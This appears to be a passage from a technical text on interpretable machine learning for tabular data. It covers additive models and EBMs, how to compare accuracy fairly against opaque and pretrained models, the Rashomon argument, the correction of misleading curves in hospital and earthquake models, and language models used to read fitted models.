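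By default, each tree has at most two levels of splits, so a feature has at most four curves. Two levels are enough to represent some interactions of three features, which a model with pairs can't represent. In one artificial test, the signs of two features determined which of four curves applied to a third. The additive model explained 48% of the variance, the model with pairs 71% and the CALM 99%. The model with pairs did slightly better when the effect of one feature changed gradually with another, explaining 97% against the CALM's 96%, because a CALM has to approximate a gradual change with a few separate curves.

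On 24 real data sets, CALMs were usually about as accurate as EBMs with pairs, though they were worse more often than better. CALMs added about eight curves to a plain GAM, whereas EBMs added about 15 heat maps. The conditions were fairly stable. When the analysts refitted the models on five overlapping parts of the data, 71% of features got the same structure every time.

Xiong and colleagues also give each feature several curves, but their model blends the curves instead of choosing one by a rule. Each curve comes from a small network called an expert, and a gate calculates each expert's weight from all the features. The builder can adjust the model by penalising differences between a feature's experts. A large enough penalty makes the experts identical, which produces an ordinary GAM.

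For the hospital data, the two diabetes experts could have the values ±1 and ±3. A graph would show that having diabetes adds between 1 and 3 days, and the model could output the exact contribution for each patient. But a reader would have to work through the gate, which combines learned codes for every feature, to find out why one patient gets 1.4 days and another 2.8. In a CALM, a condition such as "has an infection" explains the difference, so a CALM is easier to read, even though both models produce one contribution per feature.

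## Measuring what readability costs in accuracy

A readable model can't represent some patterns, so it may predict worse than an opaque one. The size of the loss depends on the data. In the invented examples of hospital stays and valves, an additive model missed anywhere from 1% of the variance to all of it. A builder therefore has to measure the loss on the actual task, by fitting both kinds of model and comparing their predictions on cases that weren't used to fit either one.

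### Running a fair comparison

The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the data into training and test cases, or into folds, before fitting anything, and use the same division for every model.
2. Fit a strong opaque model as the benchmark. For a table, try boosted trees and at least one of the pretrained models described below. Boosted trees resemble an EBM, except that each tree can use every feature, so nobody can separate the result into curves.
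3. Fit several readable models of different kinds and sizes.
4. Let both sides try the same number of settings, and choose among the settings with validation cases taken from the training data.
5. Calculate the difference in test scores, with an interval that shows its uncertainty.
6. Plot each model's test score against its size.

Unequal tuning in step 4 can reverse a result. IGANN's developers reported that their model, a GAM made from neural networks, could outperform the EBM. Billa and colleagues found that the EBM was often better, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow the EBM any interactions. Similarly, a builder who spends a week tuning the readable model and ten minutes tuning the benchmark will probably conclude, perhaps wrongly, that readability does not reduce accuracy.

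The analyst must not use the test cases to choose the settings. With 200 settings to choose from, the best validation score is partly luck, so it overstates how well the model will do. *Nested* cross-validation avoids this. The analyst sets one fold aside, chooses the settings by cross-validation within the remaining folds, refits the model, and only then tests it on the fold set aside. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared benchmark that works this way, with eight inner folds. It reports that relying on a single validation split underestimated every model's performance and favoured models that already average several fits.

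### How uncertain the gap is

Suppose a hospital tests two readmission models on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 were readmitted. The readable model has an AUC of 0.80 and the opaque one 0.81. By a standard approximation, each AUC has a 95% interval of about ±0.05, so these intervals alone seem too wide to show which model is better.

However, both models were tested on the same patients, and a patient who is hard to rank lowers both scores. If the correlation between the two AUCs is 0.9, the interval for their difference is only about ±0.024, which is still too wide to establish a gap of 0.01. With 10,000 patients and 1,000 readmissions, the interval shrinks to about ±0.008, just narrow enough to establish it.

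A computer can find this interval without a formula. It draws 10,000 patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, calculates both AUCs on that same draw, and records the difference. It repeats this a thousand times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

This interval reflects chance variation in the choice of test patients but not in the training data. The analyst can examine the effect of the training data by repeating the whole comparison on new splits. Erickson and colleagues use 30 splits for data sets with fewer than 2,500 rows and nine for larger ones, because chance affects results more in small data sets. The splits share most of their training cases, so the usual standard error across them is too small.

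A small enough test set will produce an interval that includes zero for almost any pair of models, so such an interval doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The builder should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, say 0.02, and then check whether the whole interval lies below it.

### Accuracy against size

A single gap is less informative than a series of them. Here are invented results for the hospital with 10,000 test patients:

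| Model | Parts to read | Test AUC | Gap to the benchmark (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | 5 items | 0.784 | 0.026 (0.016 to 0.036) |
| Points score | 10 items | 0.796 | 0.014 (0.005 to 0.023) |
| GAM | 20 curves | 0.806 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.011) |
| GAM with interactions | 20 curves, 10 heat maps | 0.808 | 0.002 (−0.004 to 0.008) |
| Boosted trees (benchmark) | Thousands of trees | 0.810 | |

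Most of the accuracy loss here comes from making the model short. A five-item model for a nurse loses 0.026, compared with almost nothing for the 20 curves an analyst can study. The heat maps add ten more things to read and improve accuracy by only 0.002, so the builder would probably leave them out.

The horizontal axis of such a plot needs a measure of model size, and no single measure suits every kind of model. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) observes that the interpretability of linear models often depends mainly on the number of nonzero coefficients. Billa and colleagues compare sizes only within a family of models, counting terms for linear models and nodes for trees. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas use three measures that apply to any model of tabular data: how many features it uses, how many of them interact, and how many have effects that change direction. Their software searches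 for settings that do well on accuracy and all three measures, and returns a range of models rather than a single best one.

An analyst can also use a large gap to find what the readable model is missing, by taking the validation cases on which it and the benchmark disagree most and fitting a small decision tree to the disagreement. If the tree splits on diabetes and then on infection, the readable model probably lacks an interaction between the two. Adding it may close most of the gap.

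### Two studies of readable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) address the general question most directly in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. The comparison took 68,500 model runs because it combined an extensive search over settings with cross-validation. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

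Their design improves on an earlier study by some of the same researchers. *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five additive models with six others on 12 data sets, but left every model at its default or recommended settings. Its results therefore partly reflect how well each program's developers chose those settings.

The later study concludes only that there is no strict trade-off, meaning one in which every step towards readability lowers accuracy. One good GAM is enough to refute a strict trade-off, but readable models could still be slightly less accurate on average. Kruschel and colleagues also submitted their paper in September 2024, before the release of the pretrained models that now lead the rankings.

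Billa and colleagues used many more data sets, 137 with a numerical outcome (regression) and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome (classification). Their "sixteen" methods are nine for regression and seven for classification, with four counted in both. All are readable by the authors' definition. The study can show which readable models a builder should try first, but not how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model, because it has no opaque models for comparison.

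In regression, the EBM and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, scored best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Linear models scored worst. Symbolic regression did especially well with few cases but comparatively worse as the number of cases grew, apparently because its selection rule still selected very short formulas. When one feature was strongly correlated with the outcome, all the methods did about equally well, so using the simplest one would have sacrificed little accuracy.

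In classification, the EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was well behind, but the other models' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues tried and failed to predict the best model from properties of the data, such as the number of features and the balance between outcomes. Someone predicting a yes-or-no outcome therefore has to fit several readable models and compare them.

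GOSDT's small trees took about a hundred times as long to fit as ordinary greedy trees and were slightly less accurate. But sparse models are not always slow to fit. The lasso was among the fastest regression methods, used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression, and was not significantly less accurate.

### The gap on a current benchmark

TabArena compares readable and opaque models on the same data under the same rules. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, each with 500 to 250,000 training cases. The benchmark tests most methods with one default setting and 200 random ones.

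Two groups of opaque models matter most here. Boosted-tree programs such as LightGBM and XGBoost were long the usual choice for tables. The newer group, which includes the TabPFN family, consists of neural networks pretrained on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial. These networks take the whole training table and the new cases as input, and predict the new cases' outcomes at once, without being fitted to the task.

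TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning on a data set is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and 400 points means 91%. Ratings are scaled so that an untuned random forest scores 1,000. A second measure, *improvability*, is the percentage by which the best method on a data set reduces a given method's error, averaged over data sets.

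Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, a company's report on its own pretrained model, reproduce the leaderboard of October 2026, which has 99 entries. The pretrained models in this table use default settings. The others are tuned, and each combines several settings:

| Method | Elo, all 51 tasks | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, classification | Improvability, regression |
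|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The EBM is clearly better than the linear model and clearly worse than the best opaque models. By the Elo formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of data sets, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on about 97%.

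Elo counts wins but not their size, so a tiny but consistent advantage can look enormous. Improvability gives a better idea of how large the advantage is. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena defines the error as 1 minus the AUC, so on a task where the EBM has an AUC of 0.850, its error is 0.150. If every method had its average improvability on that task, the best entry's error would be 22.1% lower than the EBM's, for an AUC of about 0.883. LightGBM would have an AUC of about 0.855 and TabPFN-3.5 about 0.871. These figures are rough, since averages over data sets don't apply exactly to any one of them and tasks with more than two classes use a different error. The best entry's result on each data set is also partly luck, because that entry is chosen from 99 by its score on the test cases.

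On this estimate, an EBM's AUC is about 0.005 lower than that of boosted trees and about 0.02 lower than that of a leading pretrained model. The analyst firm AIMultiple reports a similar gap between pretrained models and boosted trees. On data sets of 1,001 to 10,000 rows with mixed feature types, the pretrained LimiX-2 averaged 0.855 and CatBoost, the best of the older methods, averaged 0.834.

The cost is larger in regression. The same calculation puts LightGBM's typical error about 6% below the EBM's, and TabPFN-3.5's about 14% below.

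The leaderboard also shows how much tuning matters. A tuned EBM scores 1,220 without combining settings, slightly above an untuned XGBoost at 1,209. A tuned XGBoost scores 1,336, compared with 1,192 for an untuned EBM. An analyst who tuned only one of the two methods could therefore conclude that the tuned one was better.

The EBM in the table may be less readable than its name suggests. Averaging the log-odds of several EBMs gives another additive model, whose curves are the averages of the originals, but the common method of averaging their probabilities does not give an additive model. The rating of 1,220 for a single setting is therefore a fairer guide to the performance of a model that a builder could read, though even that setting averages eight fits. TabArena also has no entry for points scores or short rule lists, which would presumably lose more accuracy than an EBM.

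All of TabArena's tests use random splits, so the test cases resemble the training cases. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, adds tasks in which the test cases come from a later period or from different groups. In the tables that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, TabPFN-3.5 leads LightGBM in classification by 234 points on BeyondArena, compared with 430 on TabArena. The comparison is loose because the two lists contain different methods and data sets, but it suggests that part of the pretrained models' lead may depend on test cases resembling the training cases. BeyondArena does not include the EBM.

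### Whether the trade-off is a myth

Rudin calls the belief in a necessary trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, and traces some of its popularity to a chart from DARPA, the US military research agency. The chart arranges types of model along a line, from accurate but obscure neural networks to clear but inaccurate decision trees. It isn't based on data. Its axes have no units, and no task was specified for comparing the models. Rudin also questions whether comparing CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would be a fair test of readable models.

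*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* includes a similar chart, which it calls a "tentative representation" inspired by earlier work, although its text says that complex models are not necessarily more accurate.

Rudin argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well when the features are meaningful and the data are well prepared. In the New York power-grid project, correcting the data helped more than changing the algorithm. If that is typical, a comparison on fixed data leaves out the main benefit of readability, which is that it helps a team improve its data. A fair comparison would be between two teams, each free to improve its data, and the team using a readable model might end up with the more accurate model.

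TabArena is not such a contest. Erickson and colleagues list the lack of further feature engineering as a limitation and say that adding it could change the ranking. But nobody seems to have run the contest on a large scale, and a team using opaque models could also find errors in its data.

Rudin is right that the chart proves nothing and that a readable model need not be less accurate. The Broward County rule lists tied with every other method tried, and Rudin and colleagues mention "many real-world datasets" that have simple, accurate models. The stronger claim, that the loss of accuracy on tabular data is usually negligible, was easier to defend when boosted trees were the best alternative. On the October 2026 leaderboard, the gap between boosted trees and the leading pretrained models is much larger than the gap between the EBM and boosted trees. Someone building a new readable model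 should now expect to lose some AUC on typical tabular data, though often only a little.

### Why a simple and accurate model may exist

Breiman's Rashomon effect offers a reason to look for a simple model before seeing any results. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr gave the idea a formal version in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). For a family of models and a margin θ (theta), the *Rashomon set* contains every model f in the family with

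loss(f) ≤ loss(best model in the family) + θ

where the loss is measured on the training data. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the family that belongs to this set. If θ is one percentage point of error and the best model is wrong on 20% of cases, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21%.

Intuitively, a large set is likely to contain at least one simple model. Suppose that one model in a thousand belongs to the set, and that the family includes 5,000 simple models. If each simple model independently had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of belonging, the probability that none belonged would be 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%.

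Simple models are not random draws, so the formal argument is based instead on the assumption that every complex model in the family has a simple one nearby, meaning one with nearly the same loss. If the Rashomon set is wide enough to contain a complex model and all its near neighbours, it therefore contains a simple model.

Such a model should also do well on new cases, because a model from a small family is less likely to fit the training data well by chance. With 122 candidate conditions, there are about 1.6 trillion different five-rule lists, counting the possible predictions. A standard bound, which is looser for larger families, shows that with 6,907 training cases and conditions fixed in advance, there is a 95% probability that no list's training error differs from its true error by more than 4.8 percentage points.

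Noise can enlarge the set. Suppose that a complex model is wrong on 10% of cases and a simple one on 14%, and that somebody then flips each recorded outcome at random with probability ρ (rho). A model with error e now disagrees with the records on ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e of the cases:

| Share of outcomes flipped | Complex model | Simple model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| 20% | 26% | 28.4% | 2.4 points |
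| 40% | 42% | 42.8% | 0.8 points |

With a margin of one point, the simple model is in the set only in the last row. Semenova, Rudin and two co-authors later described another route, in which noise makes complex models do worse in validation, so analysts choose simpler families. In those families, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best.

Whether the small gap is real depends on the source of the noise. If the outcome is partly chance, as re-arrest is, no model can predict the random part, and the small gap is the real difference in accuracy. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the complex model is still four points better at predicting what actually happened, and the recording errors make its advantage look smaller.

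The argument has other limits. It shows that a simple model exists, but not that anyone can find it, and the search may be slow. Its assumption about near neighbours is plausible for a table with a few strong features but not for photographs, where no short rule over pixels comes close to a good classifier. The set also includes models from only one family, so a pretrained model from outside that family could be three points better than even the best model in the set, simple or complex.

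The size of the Rashomon set is also hard to measure directly in a large family of models. A practical sign of a large set is that very different methods reach about the same accuracy, as they did on the Broward data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that this tended to happen where the Rashomon ratio was large. A builder who sees similar accuracy across methods has good reason to keep searching for a short model.

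### Where the cost is large

The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) accepts that complex models can be more accurate when the true relationship is complicated, the data cover much of each variable's range, and there are enough cases to fit such a model. These conditions describe most of the situations in which choosing a readable model greatly reduces accuracy.

The loss of accuracy is clearest with raw images, sound and text, because the model has to build its own features from combinations of thousands of inputs. A GAM over pixels would learn a separate curve for the brightness of each pixel, so it couldn't recognise a cat that had moved to the left. Breiman's letter-recognition data, on which a random forest greatly outperformed a single tree, show a mild version of the problem. Measurements with clear names, such as the number of dark patches in a scan, can sometimes replace the pixels,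 but somebody has to make them. Readable language models have other drawbacks, including the computing needed to train them.

Readable models can also lose accuracy when three or more features interact strongly. A GAM with every pairwise term can't tell whether an odd number of three valves are open. A small tree could do it with seven splits, so the limitation is specific to the additive form. With ten valves, though, the tree would need 1,023 splits. A person could still write the rule in one sentence, but they would first have to guess what pattern to look for.

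Very large, clean data sets also favour opaque models, because they contain enough examples for a model to learn small and complicated effects. If an interaction changes the outcome for one case in a thousand, a data set of 2,000 rows contains about two examples, too few for any method to learn it reliably. A data set of ten million rows contains about 10,000. This may matter for tasks such as forecasting electricity demand, where measurements are frequent and precise.

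### Whether a gap of 0.01 matters

An AUC gap of 0.01 means the better model correctly ranks one more in every hundred random pairs of a positive and a negative case. People use the score to decide about individual cases, so the builder should express the gap as a difference in errors at the threshold where they act.

Suppose that 10,000 patients leave the hospital each year, 1,000 of them will be readmitted, and nurses have time to telephone the 1,000 with the highest predicted risk. If the scores of patients who will be readmitted and of those who won't follow bell curves of the same width, nurses using a model with an AUC of 0.80 would call about 383 of the patients who will be readmitted. With an AUC of 0.81, they would call about 398, or 15 more.

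If one call in ten prevents a readmission, those 15 calls prevent one or two readmissions a year. A readable model could easily make up for that, for example if nurses used it to correct a few dozen predictions from facts the model lacks. But in a cancer screening programme where doctors examine only the flagged scans, the same figures would mean that the readable model misses 15 more cancers in every 1,000, and most hospitals would need a very good reason to accept that.

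How much an accuracy gap matters also depends on how many cases the model is used for. A lender with two million applicants a year may lose a great deal of money from a gap that a small credit union would never notice. The gap may also not hold up on new data. If each model's AUC varies by 0.03 from one hospital to another, the builder should check whether the opaque model is still more accurate in a later year or at a second site.

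Two models whose AUCs differ by 0.01 can still be equally good at choosing which patients to call. The opaque model may gain its whole advantage by ranking low-risk patients more accurately among themselves, which doesn't affect who gets a call. Models with equal AUCs can also differ at the top of the list. Comparing the two lists of 1,000 patients directly takes a few minutes and shows the hospital which patients appear on only one of them.

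## Reading the fitted model and correcting it

A test score measures how well a model predicts for patients who get the same care as those in the training data, so a model that scores well may still be unsafe to use for decisions that change that care. Caruana and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project that ran into this problem. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

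### The asthma rule

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate program that learned if-then rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives their explanation. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If hospitals relied on the model and sent asthmatics home as low-risk, they would take away the treatment that had kept the death rate low.

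The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

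They could have tested the networks for the asthma pattern directly by switching each patient's asthma entry on and off and comparing the predictions. But people can only find a fault with this test if they already suspect it.

### The same patients, twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GAM with interactions to one of the project's data sets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died, and has 46 features. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The finished model had 56 terms, one for each feature and one for each of 10 interactions. They also fitted the same kinds of model to a much larger data set on hospital readmission. The test AUCs were:

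| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with interactions | 0.858 | 0.783 |

About 470 of the pneumonia test patients died, so if two models' AUCs have a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier hospital example, a gap of less than about 0.01 could easily be due to chance. The GAM with interactions therefore probably beats logistic regression, but its lead over LogitBoost is uncertain. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it used age and other measurements only in ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 76 to 79 and 80 to 83. When Caruana and colleagues restricted the GAM with interactions to the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

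The table omits neural networks, which the project had rejected as too risky. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them level with the GAM with interactions. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later studied the same patients in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and found GAMs comparable in accuracy to neural networks and XGBoost. Choosing a readable model seems to have sacrificed little accuracy here, although neither study reports a comparison with the pretrained models that now lead on tabular data.

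### Reading the curves

A reader needs the terms in a useful order. When there are fewer than about 50, Caruana and colleagues keep them in groups that doctors already know, such as laboratory tests and x-ray findings. They sort a longer list by importance, using a mixture of measures that includes the AUC the model loses without the term and the largest contribution the term can make for any patient. The second measure moves rare but strong effects up the list. Every graph has the same vertical scale, so that a tall curve always means a large effect. Each graph should also show the number of patients at each value and error bars from the repeated fits.

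The heart-rate curve shows why the patient counts matter. Risk is high at very low rates (10 to 30 beats a minute) and very high ones (125 to 200), and the curve barely changes between 40 and 120. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the flat section is not evidence about normal heart rates. For 91% of patients the entry is 0, apparently because staff entered 0 for any rate they considered normal or had not measured. If another hospital entered a true reading of 80, the prediction would depend on a part of the curve that no patient data supports.

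Most patients also have a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, and the model gives them a lower risk. Doctors probably didn't order the test for patients who looked well. This makes the 0 useful for prediction, but it could stop being useful if a hospital began testing everybody.

The curves for asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease contradict medical knowledge because each condition appears to protect patients. Lengerich and colleagues report reductions in the odds of death of 20% for asthma, 18% for chronic lung disease and more than 30% for a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that faster and more aggressive care explains all three patterns. The rule learner of the 1990s had found only the asthma pattern, so the project team was right to fear other hidden faults.

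Age is harder to interpret. Its contribution to the log-odds stays at −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70, and rises to +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. From 50 to 86, the odds of death nearly double. This trend is plausible, but the curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. The error bars near 67 are fairly narrow, so that jump may be real, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity or health insurance. The jump at 86 may reflect a change in how doctors treated patients, or it may be an artefact. The drop after 100 is probably overfitting, because the data include very few patients over 95 and the error bars are wide enough to allow a flat curve.

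A reader can easily invent an explanation for any bump in a curve, so bumps need to be tested. One way is to refit the model on other samples and see whether the bump reappears. Lengerich and colleagues checked some of the bumps they found against treatment records. They argue that untreated risk should change smoothly, so a jump or reversal at a round number suggests that doctors start treating patients at that number. In intensive care data, the risk of death falls once serum sodium passes 150, although such high levels are dangerous, and the records show that patients above 150 received more water and electrolytes. They also automated the search for jumps and reversals with two statistical tests. One compares how well a jump and a straight slope fit the outcomes, and the other detects changes in a curve's direction.

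### Choosing a correction

Whether a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want to keep the asthma effect, because asthmatics who get their usual care do survive more often. A hospital deciding whom to admit has to remove it.

The simplest correction is to delete the term, which leaves the average score unchanged because the fitting software has centred the curve so that its average contribution is zero. Suppose that 10% of patients have asthma and that the model lowers their scores by 0.5 log-odds relative to other patients. After centring, asthma contributes −0.45 for patients who have it and +0.05 for those who don't, so the average contribution is 0.1 × (−0.45) + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0. If the two values were −0.50 and 0, with a baseline 0.05 higher, the predictions would be the same, but deleting the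 term would raise the average score by 0.05. Even with centring, deleting the term can slightly change the average *probability*, because probability is not a linear function of log-odds.

Deleting the asthma term gives asthmatics an average risk, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous without prompt care. An expert can instead change the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but can't estimate from the data by how much. Few asthmatics in the data went without prompt care, and withholding it to find out would be unethical.

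Better data can solve some problems. A hospital could replace the zeros with actual heart rates, or record which treatments patients received and how soon. It could also add a missing feature, such as retirement, and refit the model.

Refitting without a troublesome feature is riskier, because correlated features can take over its effect. Take 1,000 invented patients, 100 of them with asthma. Wheezing has no effect of its own, but 60 of the asthmatics wheeze, compared with 45 of the other 900 patients. The death rate is 6% among asthmatics and 11% among the others. A model that includes asthma gives wheezing no weight. A model without asthma treats wheezing as protective, because the death rate is 8.1% among the 105 patients who wheeze and 10.8% among the rest. Many asthmatics still get a risk score that is too low to guide admission decisions, and so do the 45 wheezing patients without asthma,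 who never received the asthmatics' special care.

Caruana therefore advises keeping such features in the data, including race and gender where bias is a concern, and editing their terms after fitting. This works only if the fitting procedure assigned the effect to the right term, which is doubtful when two features are nearly identical. Interactions cause a similar difficulty, because part of a feature's effect can move from its own curve to a heat map without changing any prediction (Caruana, 2017, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*). Anyone who flattens the age curve should therefore also check every heat map that involves age.

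### Editing with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a free program for making such corrections by hand. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, delete it, level it, draw a straight line across it, or make it rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible. One panel shows how the edit affects accuracy, either for all patients or only for those the edit affects. Another shows how those patients differ from the rest. A third keeps a history of edits, where the user can explain or undo each one.

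Wang and colleagues used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. They deleted the asthma effect, replaced the jump near age 86 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, and gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones. The last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, most of them women. It turned two correct predictions into wrong ones, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

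Overall accuracy is a weak safeguard here, because even 28 new errors would have lowered it by only 0.0056. The recorded outcomes also reflect the treatment patients received. If asthmatics survive because of intensive care, a model corrected to rate them as high-risk will score worse on these data, even if it is sensible for deciding admissions.

The choice of editing method can matter as much as the decision to edit. In a model that predicts whether a child will be treated for sepsis, the predicted risk fluctuated as breathing rates rose above normal. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but it would also have removed a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't need sepsis treatment. The team instead constrained the curve never to fall as breathing rates rose, which kept most of the plateau.

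Seven data scientists who already used GAMs tried the program on a loan model and disagreed about what to change. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were somewhat less likely to repay than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five flattened the curve anyway. One wanted to avoid penalising people with no debt. The other expected features such as the number of open accounts to reflect inexperience instead, but still worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". An auditor can see such changes in the edit history, but can't tell from it whether they were right. Another participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, because that seemed more objective.

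### When the odd pattern is useful

*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it is edited. The paper models the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, where wet ground lost its strength and slid sideways in many places. Its EBM used five features of each site, including the depth of the groundwater, the strength of the shaking and the distance to a river. Some of the model's terms contradicted physics. For instance, very shallow groundwater lowered the predicted chance of sliding. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had slid at two of them.

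Hsiao and colleagues redrew three curves and parts of three heat maps to match physical expectations. On the test sites, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80 and accuracy from 80% to 75%. The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 others wrong. One new error was at a site 90 metres from a river, where the ground had shaken hard but stayed in place. The original model had classified the site correctly because the heat map for distance and shaking contributed −3.7, which the edit changed to +3.2.

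Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a missing feature, such as soil type, explains the odd patterns, and that the original model was sometimes right for the wrong reason. They consider the loss of accuracy acceptable. Their view would be easier to accept if the edited model predicted better for another earthquake, but they did not test this.

The comparison with asthma suggests checking whether the cause of the odd pattern will still be there when people use the model. Intensive care will not protect asthmatics who are sent home because of the model's prediction, so it is right to remove the low risk the model assigns them, even if accuracy falls. Christchurch will have the same soil in the next earthquake, so the original terms may remain useful there, though they could be misleading in another city. If nobody knows the cause, it is safer to leave the term alone where there are plenty of data,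 flag it, and look for the missing feature.

### A model with 4,456 terms

The readmission model is hard to read in full because it is so large. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and it has 4,456 terms. Reading them all at a minute per term would take about 74 hours. The researchers instead looked at three patients and, for each, at the six terms that raised the risk most.

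The first patient had a predicted risk of 93%. Four of the six terms were counts of earlier hospital stays. The patient had had 40 in all, 19 of them in the past year. The other two terms were for large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug. The second patient, also at 93%, had received cancer drugs, steroids and a drug for nausea, which suggested aggressive chemotherapy. The third patient had a typical risk of 9%, and none of the six terms contributed more than 0.07.

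These summaries make medical sense, but they leave out most of the calculation. The overall readmission rate of 8.9% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.3, and the first patient's risk to +2.6. All the terms together must add about 4.9, but the six shown add only 1.5. The other 70% comes from terms the reader doesn't see. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms give an incomplete explanation, and say that often fewer than 100 are relevant to any one patient.

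The model is still decomposable, like the 4,000-term linear model described earlier. But nobody has read it as a whole, so a fault like the asthma rule could go unnoticed among the thousands of terms. A reader who sorts the terms by how much they raise a patient's risk should check both ends of the list, because a falsely protective term would be at the bottom. Faults are also harder to correct. The first patient's four counts of hospital stays describe much the same history, so deleting one would leave most of its effect in the others.

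### Language models as readers

A language model can do some of the reading, since a program can print each curve as a list of intervals and values. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the pneumonia curves one at a time and asked for anything surprising. It pointed out impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein, and the falling risk at very high heart rates. When asked about the risk of an 82-year-old, it mistakenly converted the age contribution of 0.29 directly into a probability of 57.2%, which the researchers accepted as correct. With the baseline for a death rate of 10.9% included, the risk for an otherwise average patient is about 14%.

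A language model may also recite medical knowledge instead of reading the curve. GPT-3.5 listed five "surprises" in a pneumonia model it had not been shown. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 for a similar failure by swapping the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 described the swapped values correctly and called them counterintuitive. It also read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves.

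*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tried to make printed models easier for a language model to read. GPT-4o was asked questions about a fitted model, such as what it would predict for a given case, and had to answer from the model's printed text alone. It answered 69% correctly for ordinary linear regression and 17% for the opaque TabPFN. AI coding agents then designed hundreds of new model types. One of them, a variant of the EBM, scored 71% and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN on data sets of at most 1,000 rows. These scores don't show whether a person could read the new models.

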